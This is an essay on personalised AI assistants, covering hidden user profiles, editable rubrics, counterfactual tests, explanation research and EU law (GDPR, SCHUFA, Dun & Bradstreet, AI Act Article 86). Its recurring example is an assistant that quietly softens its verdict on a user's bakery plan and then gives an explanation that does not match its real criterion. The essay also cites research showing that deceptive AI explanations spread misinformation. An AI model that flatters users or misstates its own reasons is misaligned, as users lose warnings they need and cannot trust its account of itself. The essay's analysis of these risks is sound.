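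Differences in general quality may also have helped. Human reviewers rated the replies that addressed the personal points about 4.9 out of 5 for helpfulness and the others about 4.4. The researchers consider both scores high, but a reward model could use the difference. Style was also a weak clue. A simple classifier given only how often each reply used words such as "the" and "of" was right 61 to 65 per cent of the time.

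If Daniel's assistant displayed "values constructive feedback" and often chose replies he liked, he couldn't conclude that it was applying a criterion specific to him, because it might choose the same replies for another user, Ruth. A provider could check by swapping their rubrics. If the choices stayed the same, the personal text would not be affecting them.

A written rubric can make a large difference when a model does use it. Given the correct list of points, Gemini 3 Flash chose the right reply in 97.8 to 99.1 per cent of cases, although the test was easy for it because it had written both replies. Reward models were less accurate with the person's raw history than with no history. When a separate model first turned the history into a list of likely points, the reward models regained the lost accuracy and often did better than with no history.

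### Governing texts and the editing test

A thermostat's dial and a thermometer may both show 20 degrees, but only turning the dial changes the temperature of the room. The text on a settings page can likewise be a *governing text*, which the system must use to produce its behaviour, or a description that it writes afterwards. The two can have identical wording:

governing text: history → text → response

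description: history → response, and separately history → text

Changing "Be gentle with Daniel" to "Be frank with Daniel" should change the assistant's next verdict if the text governs what it does. If the text only describes how the assistant behaves, the edit changes what Daniel reads, but the assistant keeps softening its criticism. ChatGPT's memory summary falls between the two, because users can correct it but it may omit details that the system uses.

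A simple test tells them apart. The user edits one line and checks whether the behaviour changes in the way the line describes, and in no other way. As in any counterfactual test, this takes repeated runs with the same request. Suppose Daniel changes "gentle" to "frank", leaves a line about keeping answers under 300 words as it is, and gets these invented results:

| Feature of the answer | 100 runs before the edit | 100 runs after the edit |
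|---|---|---|
| States that the plan needs too many subscribers | 40 | 95 |
| Stays under 300 words | 98 | 97 |
| Includes an estimate of delivery costs | 70 | 30 |

The edit has the intended effect on the subscriber problem and doesn't change the length. But the assistant also gives less information about delivery costs, which isn't requested in the new line, so it fails the "in no other way" part. Daniel might never notice, because the answer now sounds as frank as he wanted.

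Existing assistants could fail either part. They could ignore a preference they can recall, as in Feng and colleagues' tests, or leave out warnings when asked only to be brief, as in Cahyono's experiment.

*Personalized RewardBench* offers indirect evidence on larger edits. When the researchers told Gemini 3 Flash to avoid a person's points instead of addressing them, reviewers' ratings for how well the reply covered those points fell from about 4.9 to 1.5, so the model clearly followed the text. Helpfulness ratings also fell by half a point, which may be a side effect or simply the result of leaving out what the person needed. The instruction reversed a whole list of about five points, and the researchers had some replies rewritten after reviewers criticised them, a form of quality control that a user who edits a single line doesn't get.

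Xie and colleagues propose a measure closer to a one-line edit. They delete one criterion from the rubric and record how much less accurate the judge becomes. This shows whether the criterion matters, but not whether it has the effect its wording suggests. The main experiments on PARL and BLUE compare whole texts, so they don't show what happens when a user changes one line. For recommendation, *SteerEval* (2026) describes steering as a potential benefit of written profiles and sets out a framework for evaluating how well the profiles steer the results. Scoring an assistant's frankness would be harder than scoring a list of films.

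### Daniel's one-line rubric

Suppose Daniel's only criterion is "Be frank about the weaknesses in my plans." The model still has to interpret "frank" through the same opaque computation as before. It might mention the subscriber problem in passing, or tell him to abandon the bakery. Results also vary between models when the criteria are the same. Using the same criteria from Auto-Rubric, Qwen3-8B scored 80.9 per cent on RewardBench 2 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 86.9. With another Qwen model, just grouping the criteria under headings raised accuracy by 1.1 percentage points.

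Models don't interpret such words arbitrarily, though. In *Personalized RewardBench*, a language model and the human reviewers agreed in 97.5 per cent of pairs on which reply better met the person's criteria. They agreed less on how well a reply met them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model gave the replies written to avoid the criteria an average of 0.39, while the humans gave them 0.12. A model might therefore pick the franker of two verdicts correctly but still accept as frank one that Daniel would find evasive.

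He could write "State the most serious problem in the first sentence" instead. Anyone can check whether an answer does that, which is why Qiu and colleagues ask for criteria with a yes-or-no answer. But this instruction is narrower than what he meant, because an assistant could follow it and then play down the problem in the rest of the answer.

Information outside the text can also influence the assistant. Daniel's prompt may still contain the chats about his rejections, and the provider may have added an instruction to be supportive. Developers might allow this because it can improve results. BLUE had its best results when it added the person's ten latest interactions to the profile, which raised its success with books from 46.6 to 51.6 per cent. Deleting a line from that profile would not remove those interactions.

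The provider can look for such influences by keeping Daniel's line fixed and replacing his history with Ruth's. If the verdict on the same plan changes, something besides the line is affecting it. The provider could then withhold the history from the part of the system that judges the plan. But the history may include facts the assistant needs, such as that 200 households have already signed up, and Daniel may have mentioned them in the same chat as a rejection. Some influences, such as safety measures, should affect verdicts without being in the line, and the provider could say so beside it.

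Working only from a text may also make an assistant less accurate, although *SteerEval* reports that most earlier studies of recommendation found written profiles did about as well as existing systems, or sometimes better. BLUE's results vary more. In tests on the same kind of product each system was trained on, an older recommender, SASRec, put the right item of clothing in the top ten 56.9 per cent of the time, compared with 40.6 per cent for BLUE. For Google's reviews of local places, BLUE reached 78.0 per cent and the best older system 66.1 per cent.

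Daniel's line would lose information too. He may want frankness about money but reassurance about job interviews, and a model trained on his full history might learn the difference. He could add a second line to cover it. Predicting his choices accurately also wouldn't quite meet his needs, because he may have picked comforting replies that he later regretted. A rubric lets him ask for something his past choices don't support, which a method that only tries to fit his history would never produce.

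A single line of instructions is easy to read but leaves length, tone and warnings to the model. Sixty criteria would cover more, but Daniel might not notice that number 43 tells the assistant to begin with strengths. More criteria don't always help the system either. When Qiu and colleagues rewarded PARL for keeping as many criteria as possible, the average number for Amazon reviewers rose from 4.0 to 6.6, and the best AI imitations then met the whole rubric slightly more often than people's own reviews did.

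An interface could shorten a long rubric by showing only the lines that differ from the provider's general standard. Daniel would then see that "be gentle", the line he most needs to find, is an exception made for him. But software would have to determine which lines count as exceptions, and if it left that one out, the page would be easy to read but would not show the reason for his softer verdict.

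## Correcting and contesting the treatment

Suppose the page shows Daniel that "be gentle" is an exception made for him. What he needs next depends on why he looked. If he only wants to understand the verdict on his plan, he can discount the praise and show it to someone blunter. The assistant doesn't have to change for that, but the explanation has to be faithful to the criteria it applied.

He may instead think the profile is false, because he found a job months ago and no longer feels discouraged. To correct it, he needs to see the entry and the chats it was based on. Or he may agree that he is easily discouraged but object to the criterion, because a discouraged man needs to hear about the subscriber problem as much as anyone else. He then needs to know what the criterion is, why the provider thinks it appropriate, and who can change it.

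### How people react to inferences about them

In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) showed 18 regular ChatGPT users what a language model could infer from their own conversations. Participants exported their histories to a tool called the Reflective Layer, which first extracts facts from a user's messages, for example that she woke up with a fever again and offered to send a client some work that night. It then draws conclusions that go beyond those facts, such as that she may feel under pressure to work while ill, and links each conclusion to the messages behind it.

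The tool sorted the inferences into six categories, including identity, relationships and goals, and estimated how sensitive each one was. In each category, participants chose one inference that stood out to them, and the tool added the most sensitive of the rest. Each participant therefore had two inferences per category to rate, except for one person who had only one about relationships, which made 215 in total.

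Participants rated 77 per cent of the inferences as accurate, and their comfort averaged 4.0 out of 5. They reported much more interest than distress, although 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Comfort depended heavily on whether an inference was both intrusive and surprising:

| How participants rated the inference | Number of inferences | Average comfort (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
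| Lowest on intrusiveness and surprise | 82 | 4.82 |
| Intrusive but not surprising | 12 | 3.17 |
| Intrusive and surprising | 23 | 1.74 |

Some of the discomfort came from mistakes. One participant pasted a job description into a chat, and the tool treated a detail in it as a fact about that participant. It treated another participant's single request as a habit. Participants found 22 inferences inaccurate and uncomfortable. Another 15 were accurate but uncomfortable, including one about legal records and gender identity. Participants also saw no use in the system having 23 of its 166 accurate inferences.

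Participants wanted to correct or withdraw false inferences and to restrict the use of true ones. Some also wanted inferences from a single task to expire. They were fairly comfortable with the AI platform using an inference to improve conversations (3.75 out of 5), but less comfortable with advertisers (2.58) or outside tools that act for the user (2.34) using it. Monteiro and colleagues propose letting users accept or reject each new inference, correct or restrict it later, and approve each outside recipient. They acknowledge that constant approvals could become a burden.

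The participants were mostly young Americans who knew AI well, and the researchers present the results as exploratory. The inferences came from the researchers' tool, so ChatGPT may not form or use the same ones. Participants rated statements about themselves and imagined uses of those statements, but never saw an inference change an answer. Someone who is happy for ChatGPT to "improve conversations" with an inference might still object if it made ChatGPT judge their business plan more gently. One participant similarly described visible recommendations as less intrusive than an unseen change in how the chatbot talks to them.

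Restriction is the control that most directly addresses Daniel's objection. If he could let the assistant use "easily discouraged" when it helps with job applications but not when it judges business plans, he could change the criterion for those plans without knowing all of it. The provider would still need to run the assistant repeatedly to show that the restriction worked.

### Explanations that only reassure

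An explanation can satisfy a user without helping with any of these aims. In 1978, the psychologist Ellen Langer and two colleagues studied how people respond when someone asks to go first at a photocopier. The reason "because I have to make copies" adds no information, but for a small favour it worked about as well as a real reason. For a larger favour, it didn't help. Langer called such information "placebic". Malin Eiband and colleagues later found that placebic explanations could produce about as much trust in an intelligent system as real ones.

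The assistant's claim that it focused on Daniel's strengths "because the plan is at an early stage" is similar, since Ruth's plan was at an early stage too. False explanations can also be persuasive, and *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) reports that they can strengthen people's belief in misinformation.

Studies of honest explanations show that trust is a poor measure of an explanation's quality. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), 213 people used a system that searches for good settings, first without an explanation and then with one. Their trust rose significantly, and the format of the explanation (visual, a set of rules or ordinary language) made no significant difference.

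*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), however, found that full explanations from programs that act on explicit beliefs and goals lowered trust compared with no explanation, possibly because they were too long or complicated. Contrastive explanations, which cover only why the program did one thing rather than another, led to higher trust than full ones. Earlier studies cited in *Right, No Matter Why* (2023) found that people tend to trust algorithmic recommendations even without an explanation.

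A provider can test its explanations by checking whether users who read them can predict the assistant's next verdict or spot a false profile. This would be more informative than measuring whether users trust the assistant more, since increased trust doesn't show that the explanations are good.

### The moral argument for explanations

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, in *The Right to Explanation*, bases such a right on what she calls informed self-advocacy. By this she means people's ability to represent their interests to decision-makers, plan around the rules and hold decision-makers to account for mistakes. Her argument can be set out in six steps:

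1. People have a right to something if it is necessary to protect a weighty and widespread interest from a standing threat, at a tolerable cost to others.
2. People have an interest in informed self-advocacy.
3. That interest is weighty in institutions that are hierarchical and that people can't reasonably avoid, because such institutions are unfair and illegitimate without it.
4. Opaque algorithms and complicated rules threaten the interest.
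5. Explanations are necessary to protect it.
6. Decision-makers can provide them at a tolerable cost.

The fifth premise needs the most defence, because evidence of a wrong might seem enough. Vredenburgh discusses Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skilled jobs he was qualified for. Every application included a personality test, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, used the score as evidence in a discrimination complaint.

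Vredenburgh argues that most applicants without a lawyer in the family would not have complained. Even with the same evidence, they wouldn't have known what the test was supposed to measure or why the employer considered it relevant. To challenge a rule, people need to know what it is and the reasons for it, which she calls a normative explanation. They also need a causal explanation of what usually leads to the result they want, so that they can plan ahead.

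The sixth premise limits what people can demand. A detailed account of every decision would cost too much and confuse most readers, so Vredenburgh asks only for high-level descriptions of the rules, provided by decision-makers or by experts who charge nothing. Her example is an Australian system for detecting welfare fraud, which treated yearly income as if it were earned evenly across the year and so sent mistaken debt notices to people with seasonal work. Someone told about this rule can see the error without reading any code.

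Other philosophers dispute the right or its basis. *No right to an explanation* argues that people have no such right in most cases and for most kinds of explanation. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, Lazar starts from governing power rather than individual interests, and argues that the public must be able to know how such power works and challenge it.

### Tone, omissions and a mistaken age

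Vredenburgh's argument gives little support to a user who wants to know why the assistant called him "mate". The tone doesn't affect his prospects in life, and he can ask for another tone or use another assistant. The third premise therefore fails, and he has no right to an explanation from the provider, though offering one might be courteous.

Daniel's case is harder because the assistant did more than change its tone. If it only phrased the subscriber problem kindly, the argument still doesn't apply. But if it played the problem down so much that he missed it, he could lose his savings. He could have consulted someone else but had no reason to think he needed to. An assistant isn't yet an unavoidable institution, but it would be closer to one if most people got their business advice from a few companies that all softened their verdicts in the same way.

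The novelist whom ChatGPT mistakes for a teenager has a stronger claim. OpenAI sets the rule, applies it to her account and restricts what she can write. She could switch to another assistant, but she would lose that option if every major provider predicted its users' ages. She also has a clear interest in correcting the mistake.

Even so, she can advocate for herself if she knows her age category, what it restricts, why OpenAI applies it in doubtful cases and how to prove her age. She doesn't need to know the full workings of the classifier, such as how much her late-night writing counted.

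An adult who objects to the rule itself needs a different explanation from one who disputes the facts. Suppose an assistant correctly identifies a user as an adult with a record of disordered eating and refuses to discuss diets with her. Proving her age or medical history won't help, because the provider already has both right. She needs the provider's reasons for refusing, so that she can argue that they don't apply to the diet her doctor has prescribed.

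### What European data protection law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people some of these rights, but the right to an explanation covers only certain decisions. Article 22 gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision that meets three conditions:

- it is a decision about that person
- it rests solely on automated processing, which includes profiling
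- it has legal effects for the person or "similarly significantly affects" them

A company may make such a decision only if a contract with the person requires it, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. When a company relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or religion, need further justification.

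Article 15(1)(h) lets people ask whether a company makes such decisions about them. At least in those cases, the company must provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" and explain the significance and expected consequences.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) explained the three conditions in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A woman identified as OQ asked SCHUFA for her data after a lender refused her a loan. The company told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but withheld the factors and their weights. It also argued that lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

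The judges rejected that last argument. A score already counts as a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, and the German court had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The judges reasoned that otherwise there would be a gap in protection, because SCHUFA would not have to explain the score and the bank usually couldn't. As Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the ruling rests on a factual finding about how much the score mattered, so it doesn't make every automated score a covered decision.

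### What counts as a meaningful explanation

The second ruling, the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), concerned a mobile phone contract for 10 euros a month. The operator refused a customer, identified as CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. But the information the agency later gave CK suggested that her credit standing was very good. The agency also told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting".

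The Court of Justice ruled that CK could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and must show her which of her data the agency used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The agency can't avoid explaining the process by saying that it is too complicated.

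The phrase "actually applied" in effect legally requires the explanation to be faithful. An assistant's own account of its reasons wouldn't meet that requirement just by sounding plausible. The judges also suggested that, for profiling like CK's, a national court could accept a statement of how far different personal data would have changed the result. This form of explanation would suit language models, because a provider can produce it by running a counterfactual test even when its engineers can't describe the model's criterion in words.

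Dun & Bradstreet had also claimed trade secrecy. The judges held that a company making this claim must give the protected information to the supervisory authority or the court, which then weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, and the judges ruled that EU law doesn't permit such a blanket exclusion. The same procedure applies if an explanation contains other people's data.

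### Does an assistant's response count?

Neither ruling concerned an assistant, so we have to work out from the three conditions whether an assistant's verdict is covered. The assistant reaches its verdict on Daniel's bakery without human involvement, and the judges interpret "decision" broadly. But advice that Daniel is free to ignore almost certainly doesn't affect him in the way that refusing a loan does. If his bank asked the assistant to assess the plan and nearly always followed its verdict, the verdict itself could be a covered decision under the reasoning in SCHUFA.

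The novelist's age category could be argued either way. OpenAI applies it automatically and it restricts what she can do, but a court might find the effect too small, particularly if she can remove the restrictions by proving her age. Her case would be stronger if the restrictions cost her paid work or if she had no way to prove her age.

Daniel also has rights under the GDPR that don't depend on Article 22. He can get a copy of the personal data a company holds about him and have inaccurate data corrected. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the judges confirmed that the right of access covers a profile the company has generated itself. So if the provider has stored "easily discouraged", he can ask for the entry and dispute it. Personal data must also be kept up to date where necessary, which would help if he has since found a job. But if the assumption existed only in activations that the provider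 never saved, there is no entry to copy or correct.

### Article 86 and the EU's omnibus

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a separate right to an explanation when an organisation makes a decision about them using the output of certain high-risk AI systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask the organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision doesn't have to be fully automated, so the right can cover one made by a bank manager who relies on an AI system's recommendation. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

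The high-risk systems in question are those listed in Annex III of the Act, except those for critical infrastructure. They include certain systems used in employment, education, migration and access to essential services. An assistant that comments on a bakery plan isn't one of them, and ChatGPT's age prediction probably isn't either. A school that graded essays with an assistant, or a bank that used one to assess creditworthiness, could come under the Act. The Act covers providers that place systems on the EU market, wherever they are based, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

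The start date for Article 86 is complicated because the EU has changed the AI Act's timetable. The amending law, the AI omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It moved the start of the high-risk rules for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Article 86 is outside the chapter on high-risk systems, so it may formally have applied since August 2026. But it depends on the high-risk category, so people may not be able to rely on it until December 2027.

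In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR through a law separate from the AI omnibus but in the same package. The draft would let a company rely on the contract exception in Article 22 even if a human could have made the decision. That would make fully automated decisions easier to justify, but it wouldn't turn ordinary advice from an assistant into a decision covered by Article 22.

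| Right | When it applies | Daniel's softened verdict | The novelist's age category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access and correction under the GDPR | The company holds personal data about the person | Covers stored notes | Covers the stored category |
| Explanation under GDPR Article 15(1)(h) | A solely automated decision has legal or similarly significant effects | Almost certainly not | Arguable |
| Explanation under AI Act Article 86 | An organisation bases a significant decision on an Annex III system | No | Probably not |

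### Reasons for keeping criteria secret

A provider may have good reasons to withhold a criterion even when users have an interest in seeing it. The best reason is that people could use it to get around a safeguard. For example, a teenager who knew the signals behind age prediction might avoid them, and someone planning to harm themselves could avoid the phrases that make an assistant suggest a helpline.

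Vredenburgh partly answers the worry about gaming. If people learn what causes a good outcome, they can improve their position honestly instead of chasing a substitute measure. A borrower who learns that high debts make people less likely to repay can pay off some debt. This doesn't work for age, because a 15-year-old can't do anything to become 18 sooner.

The argument from evasion is weak in Daniel's case. If he learned that the assistant softens its criticism when he sounds discouraged, he could write more confidently and get the franker assessment he wants. The provider might worry that telling him "we were gentle because you seemed fragile" would hurt him, but it could let him choose whether to see the explanation.

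Other people's privacy is a serious obstacle when the only way to check a result is to compare it with theirs. In CK's case, a court-appointed expert proposed that Dun & Bradstreet give her a list of scores calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after her own. The list could help her catch a false explanation but could also expose other customers' data.

An assistant's provider can usually avoid this problem by running Daniel's own plan again without his rejections, instead of showing him what Ruth got. But the evidence behind a profile can still expose someone else. In Monteiro and colleagues' study, some inferences came from another person who used the same account. If a page linked those inferences to their source, one user could read the other's messages.

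Trade secrets justify withholding some details but not everything. A company that has spent years developing a classifier has a fair interest in keeping its exact design from competitors. Telling one person that a different age or income would have changed the result reveals much less. But enough exact answers could reveal a simple formula. If a score is the sum of five weighted factors, anyone who learns exactly how much each factor changes the score will know all five weights. A company can reduce this risk by telling each person only about the changes that matter to their case.

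### Auditors and appeals

An independent auditor could examine a criterion that the provider can't safely publish. The provider would give the auditor confidential access to the assistant, and the auditor would run counterfactual tests on it. The auditor could then publish a general finding, such as "discouraged users hear about serious risks less often", without revealing anyone's chats or the model's weights.

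European data protection authorities already have some of the necessary powers. Under the GDPR, they can demand the personal data and other information they need from a company, and their staff have a duty of secrecy. But an audit covers only what the auditor decides to test. It might also show that an assistant treats most discouraged users well and miss what happened to Daniel.

An appeal can help an individual even if the provider reveals little about how it decided. An adult whom ChatGPT mistakes for a teenager can remove the restrictions by verifying their age through Persona, without learning which signals led to the mistake. According to OpenAI, Persona deletes the selfie or identity document used for verification within seven days and passes on only a date of birth or an age estimate. The option to verify may not be available if no new prediction has moved the account into the teen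 category.

This kind of appeal works because people can prove their age independently of the prediction. Daniel has no comparable document to show that he is hard to discourage. If he is easily discouraged, evidence about him wouldn't help, because he objects to the criterion itself. Someone at the provider would have to be willing to reconsider whether discouraged users should get softer verdicts, and Daniel would have to know about the rule to raise the question.

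A simpler remedy for advice like Daniel's would be a button that sends the same plan to the assistant without his personal history and shows both answers side by side. The provider wouldn't have to publish the criterion or anyone else's data. One pair of answers wouldn't prove how the assistant judges Daniel, but he would be more likely to hear about the subscriber problem before signing a lease.
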